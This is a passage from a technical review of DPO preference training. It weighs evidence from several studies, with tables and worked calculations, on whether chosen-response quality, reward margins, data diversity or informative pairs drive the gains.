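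Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses limit how good the trained model can be. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the rejected distribution π_l cancels the reference distribution π_ref, and the trained model reproduces the chosen distribution π_w. They argue that the choice of rejected responses often matters less, because two rejected distributions that differ only where chosen responses are rare can produce similar ratios of chosen to rejected probability everywhere else. The chosen and rejected distributions must differ for the model to learn anything, but once they do, Pan and colleagues expect little benefit from making the rejected responses worse.

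The ceiling depends on β, though. Pan and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their experiments, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. Suppose 60% of the chosen responses to a prompt are correct, compared with 50% of both the rejected responses and the reference model's. With β = 1, the optimal model is correct 60% of the time, the same as the chosen responses, but with β = 0.1 it is correct 98% of the time.

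The formula predicts gains even when the chosen responses are worse than the reference model's own. If the reference model is correct 50% of the time, the chosen responses 30% and the rejected ones 20%, the optimal model with β = 1 is correct 63% of the time. Delta learning's central claim is that such gains are possible, so the theorem is compatible with both explanations.

The independence assumption also fails for data in which someone compares two responses and then labels one chosen and the other rejected, though it holds for delta learning, where separate models write the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, every pair contains both, and judges prefer A 80% of the time. If β = 1 and the reference model produces both equally often, DPO's optimum gives A a probability of 80%. The formula instead gives A odds of 16 to 1, or a probability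 of 94%, because A makes up 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones, and B the reverse.

If a reward model labels the pairs, the higher-scoring response is always marked as preferred. The loss then keeps falling as the implicit margin grows, so it has no finite optimum. Pan and colleagues built their datasets this way, sorting the responses to each prompt by reward score, so their experimental results have to be judged without relying on the theorem.

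### Do rejected responses dominate the loss?

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same loss in *Rethinking DPO*. They argue that a model can minimise the loss by pushing the probability of the rejected response close to zero, whatever happens to the probability of the chosen one.

To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs. Both log-probabilities fell, showing likelihood displacement, though training for so long on so little data probably exaggerated the effect.

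Their remedy, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

λ · π(rejected|x) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(rejected|x)

Once the rejected response is unlikely, the mixture can hardly fall further, so the model can only reduce the loss by making the chosen response more likely. With λ = 0.5, the method beat plain DPO on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. It scored 27.15 against DPO's 25.25 with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and 74.28 against 72.73 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

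Whether one response "dominates" depends on the measure. Cho and colleagues measure how fast the loss changes with each response's probability, and that rate grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. The two responses always have equal weight if the change is measured against log-probabilities, as in the DPO gradient.

Their argument also concerns which response's probability changes, while Pan and colleagues ask which response's quality affects the final model, so both could be right. If anything, the success of Bounded-DPO suggests that continuing to lower the probability of rejected responses is the less useful part of training. But the falling probabilities of chosen responses rule out a simple version of the chosen-quality explanation, in which DPO works by teaching the model to imitate those responses.

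### Best-of-n sampling improves both at once

Rejection sampling can't separate the two explanations if it always pairs the best response with the worst. The table shows what happens on average as the number of samples grows, assuming the rewards of a model's responses follow a standard normal distribution.

| Samples | Reward of the best | Margin, best over worst | Margin, best over a random other |
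|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.06 | 1.37 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.85 | 1.63 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.53 | 1.88 |

The best and worst responses are equally far from the mean reward on average, so the average margin between them is twice the best response's average distance from the mean. If a model improves when its developers increase the number of samples from 2 to 8, the better chosen response and the larger margin explain the improvement equally well.

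Pairing the best response with a random one of the others changes the margin without changing the chosen response's reward. With 8 samples, the margin shrinks from 2.85 to 1.63 while the reward stays at 1.42. Khaki and colleagues made this comparison in their RS-DPO experiments, using 16 samples per prompt.

| Training data | HH-RLHF: MT-Bench | HH-RLHF: AlpacaEval | WebGPT: MT-Bench | WebGPT: AlpacaEval |
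|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 5.12 | 60.2% | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Best over random | 5.07 | 70.0% | 5.04 | 69.9% |
| Best over worst | 5.34 | 72.5% | 5.24 | 69.2% |

Pan and colleagues cite these results as evidence that the rejected response matters little. That seems right on AlpacaEval, where both rules added 9 to 12 points and the differences between them are no larger than the standard error of a single score.

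On MT-Bench, by contrast, models trained on best-over-random pairs scored 0.20 to 0.27 lower than those trained on best-over-worst pairs, and slightly lower than the model before preference training. With HH-RLHF, the drop below the starting model came entirely from the second turn of the conversations, where the score fell from 4.54 to 4.38. Khaki and colleagues suspect that a random pick is sometimes nearly as good as the best response, which makes the pair a poor training example.

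### Changing one response at a time

Pan and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the two explanations more clearly. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and gathered responses from the original dataset, its Tülu 3 version and Mistral models. They scored the responses with a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and kept five per prompt, labelled best, high, medium, low and worst. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on different combinations of these responses and averaged the results over three runs.

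In the table, the chosen scores and margins are averages from the reward model. The last column is the average score on four other benchmarks: GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge).

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen score | Margin | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Low over worst | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8 | 68.3 |
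| Medium over worst | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| High over worst | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Best over worst | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best over low | −0.93 | 3.97 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best over medium | −0.93 | 3.25 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best over high | −0.93 | 2.29 | 33.6 | 69.1 |

Pan and colleagues emphasise that when the worst response was always the rejected one, using a better chosen response raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. This result alone doesn't favour their explanation, because the margin between the chosen and rejected responses also more than doubled, from 3.64 to 7.61.

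Comparing rows with different rejected responses is more informative. "Best over low" and "low over worst" have similar margins, but "best over low", which has the better chosen responses, did 8.7 points better. "Best over high" also beat "high over worst" by 2.7 points, even though its margin was less than half as large.

On AlpacaEval 2, raising the chosen response's score from "low" to "best" increased the win rate by 2.7 points per point of reward, while lowering the rejected response's score from "high" to "worst" increased it by only about 0.5. Each point of reward widens the margin between the two scores equally in both cases, so the margin alone can't explain the difference unless the benefit of widening it had already levelled off.

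A second experiment with the original UltraFeedback responses held each property nearly constant in turn.

| Comparison | Change in chosen score | Change in margin | Change in AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, wide margins | +2.17 | +0.09 | +8.7 |
| Better chosen responses, narrow margins | +3.03 | −0.15 | +7.1 |
| Wider margin, identical chosen responses scoring −2.98 | 0 | +1.62 | +1.4 |
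| Wider margin, identical chosen responses scoring −3.56 | 0 | +3.17 | +0.8 |

This is the best evidence for the chosen-quality explanation. When the margin is held equal, pairs with better chosen responses also have better rejected responses, so either could cause the gain. But when the chosen responses are identical, better rejected responses slightly lower the win rate, so the chosen responses are the likely cause.

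Pan and colleagues also report gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points from wider margins at "constant" chosen quality. Those comparisons are less well controlled, because the chosen scores differed by 1.4 and 0.6 points, enough to explain much of the gain.

Quality was measured throughout by a single reward model, whose scores may favor the same kinds of responses as AlpacaEval's judge. If so, choosing the highest-scoring responses would raise the win rate more than general quality.

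### The same design, credited to the margin

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, also improved the chosen responses while keeping the rejected ones fixed, but they attribute the gains to the margin between the two. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on maths problems. s1-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, wrote every rejected solution, and increasingly capable models, with up to 49 billion parameters, wrote the chosen ones. Maths scores barely changed, while science and coding scores rose as the model writing the chosen solutions became more capable.

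Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to the growing gap between the chosen and rejected solutions. For example, a judge's scores for how well each step followed from the previous one differed by 0.96 points in the first dataset and 2.08 in the last. But the same model generated the rejected solutions throughout, so every increase in the gap is also an improvement in the chosen solutions. The same results could therefore support Pan and colleagues' view.

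In another experiment, Lee and colleagues varied the chosen and rejected responses separately. They sampled from one model, Nemotron-4B, to get correct and incorrect solutions to 3,500 problems, and trained on all four combinations, including incorrect solutions preferred to correct ones. The table gives average scores on science benchmarks.

| | Rejected solution incorrect | Rejected solution correct |
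|---|---|---|
| Chosen solution correct | 57.26 | 56.72 |
| Chosen solution incorrect | 57.09 | 56.63 |

Making the rejected solution incorrect added about 0.5 points, while making the chosen solution correct added only 0.1 to 0.2. This is the reverse of what Pan and colleagues found, although the differences are small enough to be noise. Correctness is only one part of a solution's quality. Training on any of the four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions raised the maths score by 0.8 to 1.9 points from about 71.1, so something other than the final answer must have helped.

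### Delta learning from the same starting model

Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT as well, so the starting model can't explain why they credit the margin instead.

Their comparison with SFT sharpens the disagreement. As the chosen-quality explanation predicts, SFT helped only if the responses came from a model stronger than the starting model, and it helped more the stronger that model was. But DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model brought larger gains than SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter one.

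Part of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. Pan and colleagues rely mainly on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues average 11 benchmarks. In Pan's experiment, the effect of chosen quality was much weaker on the four benchmarks other than AlpacaEval 2. On those four, "high over worst" scored 70.4 and "best over low" scored 69.9, even though "high over worst" had worse chosen responses. Raising the chosen score by one point improved results less than twice as much as lowering the rejected score by one point, whereas on AlpacaEval 2 it improved them five times as much.

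But Geng and colleagues also got strong results on AlpacaEval 2. Training on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT from 12.2 to 36.1, although the 3B Qwen model that wrote the chosen responses scores only 17.8. Training on the Tülu 3 data, whose chosen responses GPT-4o rated much higher, raised it to 32.8. The AlpacaEval score of the model that wrote the chosen responses predicted the result poorly. Llama 3.2 3B scores 18.7, slightly more than the Qwen model, but pairs with its responses as the chosen ones raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT only to 24.9.

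**Range of quality.** Geng and colleagues took their chosen responses from models that ranged from far weaker than the starting model to far stronger, so a lack of variation in quality probably doesn't explain why they didn't find the effect. However, Pan and colleagues picked the highest-scoring response for each prompt, while Geng and colleagues used whatever the larger model wrote. A model's average quality can hide large differences between prompts, so the two studies' ranges aren't directly comparable.

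Both groups could be right if the quality of chosen responses matters only up to the starting model's own level, as Geng and colleagues found, and if Pan's lower tiers fall below that level. Pan's results on the four other benchmarks fit this fairly well. When the worst response was the rejected one, going from "medium" to "high" chosen responses added about 1.8 benchmark points per point of reward, compared with about 0.4 for going from "high" to "best".

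Scores on AlpacaEval 2 didn't level off in the same way. The step from "high" to "best" added 5.6 points, more than any earlier step. A threshold could explain this only if even the "high" responses were worse than the starting model's own. Pan and colleagues don't report how their reward model scored the starting model's responses, so we can't tell from their data whether this was the case.

The experiment gives some support to delta learning. Training on "low over worst" pairs, in which the chosen response ranked fourth out of five, raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.7% to 25.8%. This increase was more than half as large as the one from "best over worst" pairs.

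*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a failure that is also consistent with a threshold. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer the responses of a 7-billion-parameter search model to those of the 3-billion-parameter version lowered its score on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points. Qwen3-8B was stronger than both search models. But Geng and colleagues got gains from chosen responses well below their starting model's level, so being below the threshold doesn't always cause harm.

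Good chosen responses and a clear gap are also not always enough. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* also trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on several datasets, each built from a single pair of models. Some of the larger models in these pairs had around 30 billion parameters, so their responses should have been far better than the student's. On average, these datasets lowered the student's score on four benchmarks by 0.14 points. The original dataset, with responses from many models, raised it by 4.80 points, even though the larger models in the single pairs produced higher-quality responses.

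## The view that diverse data drives the gains

A preference label compares two responses, so it gives no direct evidence about a third. If every answer to the vitamin D question were a long list, the labels could show which list people prefer, but not whether they would rather read two sentences. Similarly, a dataset without maths problems has no examples of what makes one maths solution better than another. According to the diversity explanation, preference training works when the data cover many kinds of response and task, and neither wide margins nor excellent chosen responses can make up for missing kinds.

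Diversity may also help a model learn the intended preference from its labels. If chosen responses differ from rejected ones in the same incidental way throughout a dataset, nothing in the data separates that difference from quality.

### The coverage theorem

Pan and colleagues, whose experiments favour the quality of chosen responses, also formalise the first of these arguments. Their coverage theorem shows that if a response with a high true reward can never appear in the data, as either the chosen or the rejected response, a step of DPO training leaves its probability unchanged.

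A companion result shows that a response in the data becomes more likely if it beats its opponents more often than the model's implicit rewards predict, and less likely if it wins less often. A response that wins 80% of its comparisons therefore loses probability if the model predicted 90%. Even under the theorem's assumptions, coverage allows training to make a good response more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

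The proof treats the log-ratio of each response as a separate number that training can adjust without touching the others. Language models don't work like this, because the same parameters produce every response. A small training step of size η on one pair changes the log-probability of any other response y′, to any prompt x′, by about

η · β · (1 − σ(m)) · ⟨∇log π(y′|x′), ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)⟩

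where m is the pair's implicit margin. The theorem needs the inner product at the end to be zero for every response outside the data, which shared parameters make very unlikely.

The result isn't exact even for a model that stores a separate raw score for each response, because probabilities must add up to one. Suppose responses A, B and C have probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, and the data rank A above B. A step that raises A's raw score by 0.1 and lowers B's by 0.1 increases C's probability from 30% to 30.8%, although C never appears in the data.

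Taken literally, the theorem would also mean that a model learns nothing about new prompts from DPO. The responses a model writes on AlpacaEval 2 are almost never in its training data, so every improvement on that benchmark requires that training on one response also changes others.

The weaker claim that gaps in coverage leave a model's behaviour uncontrolled still holds. Labels determine which of the compared responses should score higher, but how the model generalises determines what happens to all other responses. Sometimes that goes badly, as when training on "No" and "Never" made "Yes" more likely in Razin and colleagues' experiment, or when Geng and colleagues' model wrote 81 bold sections. These gaps are a good reason to want diverse data, but they don't stop the model from improving.

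The theorem also implies little about how varied the data should be. It requires only that the data include high-reward responses, and one excellent response per prompt could be enough. Pan and colleagues therefore use it to argue for better responses as much as for more varied ones.

### Labelling two responses out of 128

Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, tested candidate diversity as a way to save on labelling. Their method, AEPO, samples many responses to each prompt, picks a small subset that is both representative and varied, and sends only that subset to the annotator. In their experiments the subset was two responses out of as many as 128. For two responses a and b, the rule picks the pair with the highest value of

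t(a) + t(b) − λ · s(a, b)

Here s is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, t is a response's average similarity to the other samples, and λ sets how much diversity counts. Suppose A and B are near-copies, with a similarity of 0.98 and a t of 0.80 each. C has a t of 0.70 and a similarity to A of 0.60. With λ = 0, the rule ranks A and B (1.60) above A and C (1.50). With λ = 1, it ranks A and C (0.90) above A and B (0.62).

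Jinnai and Honda call the first two terms the quality objective, because in tasks such as translation the most typical output is often good. But the terms measure only how typical a response is, and no reward model or judge evaluates the responses until labelling.

Jinnai and Honda trained Mistral-7B on its own responses, using a reward model in place of human annotators. They mainly compared their method with best-and-worst pairing, which needs a label for every sample. To keep the total number of labels equal, they gave best-and-worst pairing fewer prompts. The table shows win rates against the starting model, scored by a second reward model and averaged over three runs.

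| Pairing rule | Labels per prompt | Share of prompts used | AlpacaFarm | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | HH-RLHF, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 2 | All | 57.1% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| Best and worst of 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 58.2% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Best and worst of 8 | 8 | 1/4 | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.2% |
| AEPO, λ = 1 | 2 | All | 60.3% | 62.1% | 71.6% |
| Best and worst of 128 | 128 | All | 67.3% | 64.9% | 72.4% |

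On harmlessness, AEPO came within a point of a method that used 64 times as many labels. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, it beat random pairs by about three points but was seven points behind best-and-worst pairing with unlimited labels. On helpfulness, it was barely better than random pairs, and best-and-worst pairing on a quarter of the prompts did better. When labels are easy to get, as they are with a reward model, these results support labelling everything.

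The gains also vary with the evaluation. With a third reward model, PairRM, AEPO scored 57.0% on AlpacaFarm, compared with 55.5% to 56.2% for random pairs. In single runs with more trainable parameters, AEPO and best-and-worst of 4 scored about the same, at 63.6% and 63.7%.

To find out what drives the improvement, Jinnai and Honda varied λ, the weight on diversity. On AlpacaFarm the win rate was 55.3% at λ = 0, 60.3% at both 0.5 and 1, and 59.8% at 2. They conclude that both quality and diversity matter. But their examples show why λ = 0 did worse than random selection. For a prompt asking for a paraphrase of a sentence about cold weather, the method picked two identical responses. An identical pair has no effect on DPO, whether diversity or wide margins drive the gains. The ablation shows that the two responses must differ, which supporters of wide margins would also say, and that increasing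 λ beyond 0.5 made little difference.

Unlike most studies, the AEPO study measured diversity. AEPO's pairs had lower embedding similarity than random pairs and a larger share of distinct words. The first result was nearly guaranteed because the selection rule used the same embedding model, but the second is an independent check. But the selected responses also had a higher average reward, and the study didn't hold the reward margin fixed. Because diversity and quality rose together, the comparison with random pairs can't separate their effects.

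There is also little sign that diverse responses helped on unfamiliar tasks. The model trained with λ = 1 scored slightly below the model trained on random pairs on each of four standard benchmarks, including 44.3 against 46.4 on TruthfulQA. The λ = 0.5 model scored above the random-pairs model on three of the four. Most of these differences are within the margin of error.

### Five open datasets

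Prompt diversity is harder to vary on its own, because changing the prompts also changes the responses. *When Data is the Algorithm* compared five public datasets: TuluDPO (the Tülu 3 preference data), a mixture called ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. The study trained eight models on each dataset, keeping each model's settings the same across datasets, and averaged their scores on 14 benchmarks. It then built a sixth dataset, UltraMix, from parts of the other five.

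The second column of the table gives the effective number of categories, a diversity score calculated from the published task shares. The study used labels for 12 task categories but didn't turn them into a diversity score.

| Training data | Effective task categories | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | – | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 1.0 | 50.2 | 58.1 |
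| UltraFeedback | 5.9 | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO | 6.0 | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| HelpSteer | 6.1 | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| TuluDPO | 6.7 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix | 6.5 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

TuluDPO, the most varied of the original datasets, did best on these two models and on the other six. But it is also much larger than the other general-purpose datasets, with about 270,000 pairs. HelpSteer has the second most even task mix of the five datasets but some of the worst results. It is small, about 35% of its prompts are rated average or worse for clarity, and its chosen and rejected responses often score almost the same.

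The code dataset is the clearest test of what happens without variety. It raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9 to 70.7, the largest gain from any original dataset. But Llama's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 55.0 to 45.1, and its score on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, fell from 60.4 to 53.4. The diversity explanation predicts such losses, but Qwen, which had gone through the same supervised fine-tuning, gained as much on HumanEval and lost nothing on the other two tests. So whether narrow data damages a model's other abilities depends on the model.

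Models also improve on tasks that the data barely contain. Only 3.6% of UltraFeedback's prompts are maths problems, yet training on it raised Llama's score on MATH from 12.1 to 18.8. ORPO, which has eight times that share of maths, raised it to 20.4. Even the code dataset, which has no maths category, raised it by three points. These results are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the coverage argument.

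### What makes UltraMix better

All eight models scored higher when trained on UltraMix than on any of the original datasets, and UltraMix has 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO. Its first version kept 170,000 pairs, each with a clearly written prompt that wasn't very easy and a chosen response whose reward was fairly high and above that of the rejected one. The second version nominally added 17,000 maths and coding pairs. The third and final version added 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with slightly less clear prompts.

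Much of the improvement comes from filtering out bad labels. An independent reward model disagreed with 20% to 30% of the labels in the four general datasets. Removing the pairs it disagreed with, and changing nothing else, raised the average score by 0.5 to 1.5 points for each of the five datasets, on both Llama and Qwen. TuluDPO, the largest dataset, scored 54.9 with Llama and 60.5 with Qwen after this filtering. The first version of UltraMix, which used four more sources and several more filters, did no better, scoring 54.2 and 60.5.

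Adding sources could lower scores. One ablation pooled all five datasets and removed only the pairs with doubtful labels. The pooled set scored 51.7 with Llama and 57.8 with Qwen, about three points below TuluDPO with the same filter. Pooling also changed the task mix, but the drop shows that a wider range of sources is not enough on its own to improve scores.

The later changes to the task mix look more effective, raising UltraMix from 54.2 to 56.0 with Llama and from 60.5 to 62.1 with Qwen. The study credits the added tasks, especially the last 3,000 pairs, but its own figures make this doubtful. UltraFeedback's share fell from 15.0% of the first version to 4.4% of the last, or from about 25,500 pairs to 8,400, even though the dataset grew. The final versions must therefore have replaced thousands of pairs as well as adding some, perhaps when the study removed duplicate prompts.

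The effective number of task categories fell from 6.6 in the first version to 6.5 in the last, both below TuluDPO's 6.7. By this measure UltraMix isn't more diverse, though its balance of tasks may be more useful. The task shares are also uncertain, since a second breakdown in the study lists information-seeking as 48.6% of TuluDPO instead of 38.3%.

Size alone doesn't explain UltraMix's lead over TuluDPO, because UltraMix is smaller. Size could still explain part of the gain from the first version to the last, which had 12% more pairs. The ablations don't include a random subset of TuluDPO with 190,000 pairs, which would have shown how much performance, if any, TuluDPO loses by shrinking.

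The study also compared breadth with wide margins on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset. Keeping only pairs whose reward gap was above the 60th percentile lowered the average by 1.1 points with Llama and 0.7 with Qwen. Removing only the pairs with doubtful labels raised it by 0.7 and 0.4. Selecting for wide margins discarded more than half of the data, so the drop could come from missing kinds of prompt or from having too few pairs.

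### More models behind the responses

The second argument, that diversity stops a model from mistaking style for quality, has a formal version in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Suppose one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Let p_c and p_r be the shares of their responses that have some irrelevant feature, such as bold headings. Someone who sees only that feature can guess which response is the chosen one with an accuracy of

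1/2 + 1/2 · |p_c − p_r|

If the first model uses bold headings in 80% of its responses and the second in 40%, the accuracy is 70%. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce it. A feature can also be balanced across the whole dataset but still predict which response was chosen within each subject. If the chosen model uses a feature in 90% of maths answers and 10% of coding answers, and the rejected model does the opposite, the feature is no better than chance across a dataset split evenly between the two subjects, but 90% accurate within each. A model that recognises the subject can exploit the feature.

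With many generators, the formula uses the average of p_c − p_r over all pairs, and positive and negative gaps can cancel. They won't cancel if better models share a trait, such as writing longer answers.

Real single-pair data contain strong cues of this kind. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, while the chosen response was longer in only 55% of the original multi-model dataset. On school maths problems, a simple classifier that used only formatting separated chosen from rejected responses well for one pair of models and perfectly for another. During training, models also learned to rank responses far more accurately in single-pair data than in the multi-model data, without doing better on benchmarks. This suggests they were learning to tell the two generators apart.

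To test whether more generators would help, the study kept the same prompts and drew responses from nine models. It sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark score and, instead of using a judge, always labeled the response from the higher tier as preferred. The table gives the average change in score over seven benchmarks.

| Model trained | Average of single-pair datasets | Nine generators |
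|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-IT | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Three of the four models gained more with nine generators, though all four remained well short of their results with the original dataset, in which a judge had ranked the responses. Much of the gain came from IFEval, which tests instruction following. Qwen1.5-4B-Chat gained 9.1 points there, so its other six scores must have fallen by almost a point on average. IFEval scores also helped determine which generators went into the top tier, so the models may have learned from chosen responses that were especially good at following instructions.

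The design also only partly matches the theory. Top-tier models wrote only chosen responses and bottom-tier models wrote only rejected ones, so any habit that separates these tiers still predicts the label. Only middle-tier models wrote both. The study counted generators without measuring how much their responses differed, and changing the generators also changed response quality and the margin between chosen and rejected responses.

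*Data-DPO* (2026) adds quality and diversity separately, but it selects training examples for models that handle images and text, not preference pairs. Random selection scored 95.3 on its overall performance measure. Selecting examples by a learned score of how well they suit the model being trained gave only 92.3, because it favored a narrow range of easy examples. Adding a quality score raised this to 93.3, while adding a diversity score instead raised it to 99.3. Using quality and diversity without the learned score gave 100.2. Diversity helped a great deal here, but partly because it restored variety that the learned score had removed.

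None of these experiments varies diversity while holding the number of pairs, the quality of the responses and the margin fixed. Such a test looks feasible for candidate diversity. If the reward scores of 200 responses to a prompt are roughly normal, five or six should fall within a quarter of a standard deviation of the point 2 SD above the mean, and as many around the point 2 SD below it. Researchers could pair a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one for each prompt, using the most similar pair in one dataset and the least similar pair in another. The two datasets would have the same prompts and nearly the same scores and margins, so a difference between the trained models would be evidence that the texts themselves affect the result.

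## The view that informative pairs drive the gains

Margin, chosen quality and diversity are properties of the data, but according to the informativeness explanation, a pair's value also depends on the model. A pair that teaches one model something does not help a model that has already learned it, and can make another model worse.

The DPO gradient supports this view, because it gives almost no weight to a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide implicit margin. The view would also explain why the same data can affect models so differently. For example, training on coding pairs lowered Llama's score on a science test by ten points but didn't lower Qwen's. Wide margins in the data, good chosen responses and diverse prompts might then help only because they bring in more pairs that the model hasn't mastered.

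### Buying a label and keeping a pair

Researchers use informativeness to choose which pairs to annotate and, later, which labelled pairs to train on. A small implicit margin means different things for the two choices.

Before a pair is labelled, its margin has a size but no sign, because nobody has said which response is better. If the margin is zero, the model gives each response a 50% chance of winning, and the label carries one bit of information. If the margin is 3, the model gives one response a 95% chance of winning, and the label carries only 0.28 bits on average, assuming that probability is accurate.

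After labelling, the margin can be negative, meaning the label contradicts the model's ranking. Suppose 80% of labels are right, and the model ranks 55% of low-confidence pairs and 90% of high-confidence pairs correctly. If label errors and model errors are independent, a label that contradicts the model is wrong 23% of the time on low-confidence pairs and 69% of the time on high-confidence pairs. The contradictions that would teach the model most are therefore also the most likely to be labelling errors.

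Skipping an unlabelled pair saves the cost of labelling it, while dropping a labelled pair saves only computing time. Dropping a labelled pair therefore makes sense mainly if it would do harm or take up training that better pairs could use.

### Small margins before labelling

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested whether pairs with a small implicit margin are more useful to label. They trained Llama-3-8B with SFT and DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples, then sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts. For each prompt, they chose one pair of responses to be labeled by PairRM, a reward model used in place of human annotators. Choosing the pair with the smallest implicit margin gave the best results on AlpacaEval 2, followed by choosing a random pair and then the pair with the largest margin.

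They also took a random pair for each prompt and ranked the pairs by margin across the whole dataset. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 lowered the win rate, while adding the 5,000 with the smallest margins to the other 15,000 raised it considerably.

The random sets were the same size, so the comparison is fair. Higher-quality chosen responses are also unlikely to explain the result, although Yang and colleagues didn't report those responses' scores. If two responses are nearly tied in quality, the better one is only about average, whereas the better of two random responses is usually above average.

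Yang and colleagues suggest that large-margin pairs fail because the model overfits to pairs it is confident about, but DPO gives little weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. PairRM's labels contradicted the model's ranking on about 37% of the pairs with the largest margin for their prompt. If those margins are around 2, the contradicted pairs carry 81% of the total weight at the start of training, so most of the training would go into reversing the model's most confident rankings. Training on these pairs didn't help even when PairRM was also the judge.

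Over three rounds of 5,000 new labels each, small-margin selection kept improving the model, while random selection stopped helping after one or two rounds and then made the model worse. Yang and colleagues also recommend collecting more labels in early rounds than in later ones, but the evidence for this is weak. The final win rate, judged by GPT-4, was 13.5% with more labels early, 13.1% with an even split and 12.1% with more labels late.

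In Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes helped much less than randomly chosen pairs. One possible reason is that the outcome can be uncertain because the two responses are equally good, in which case the model learns little from the label.

### Why uncertainty alone picks near-duplicates

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, separate ties from ignorance by training several small networks on top of a frozen language model. Each network k predicts a probability p_k that the first response wins. The uncertainty score is

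U = H(average of p_k) − average of H(p_k)

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. If every network gives 50%, both terms are one bit and U is zero, because the networks agree that the pair is a toss-up. If half give 90% and half give 10%, the average is still 50%, but each network's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, so U is 0.53. Any one of these networks would look confident by itself, with a margin of 2.2 in one direction or the other. Only the disagreement between them reveals that the data haven't settled the question.

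This score can still select redundant pairs when annotators work in batches, as they must if retraining after every label takes too much compute. Suppose the pool contains 50 near-copies of a question on which the networks disagree. All 50 get the same high score and go to the annotators, even though the first few labels would have resolved the disagreement on most of the others. Melo and colleagues attribute the result of an earlier study by Gleave and Irving, in which choosing preference labels by uncertainty did no better than choosing at random, to this redundancy and to poor uncertainty estimates.

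Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term that favours prompts unlike those already selected:

score = U + λ · (log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d)

D(x) is twice the distance from prompt x to its k-th nearest neighbour in the whole pool, so it is large for unusual prompts. The count n(x) is the number of selected prompts within that neighbourhood, d is the number of embedding dimensions, and ψ is a function that grows roughly like a logarithm. The constant λ weights the second term. After each pick, the method updates the counts, which lowers the scores of similar prompts before any label arrives. The uncertainty scores change only after annotators label the batch and the networks are retrained.

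BAL-PM needed 33% fewer human labels than random selection to train a model to predict preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and 68% fewer for summaries of news articles. Melo and colleagues didn't test whether the selected labels would produce a better-aligned language model, and the method doesn't account for how good the chosen responses are.

Diversity and informativeness are complementary here because the value of a label depends on which other labels are in the batch. The 1,000 pairs with the highest individual scores usually aren't the 1,000 from which a model would learn the most. But diversity can't replace uncertainty as a selection criterion. A prompt of random characters would be far from all others in embedding space, and the networks can still disagree about a common question. BAL-PM also measures only prompt diversity, so it treats two very different pairs of responses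 to the same prompt as near-duplicates.

### Small implicit gaps after labelling

Qi and colleagues applied a small-margin rule to pairs that already had labels. They kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit margins, computed by a Llama 3 model, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on them. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Dataset | Lowest 10% | Random 10% | Full dataset |
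|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

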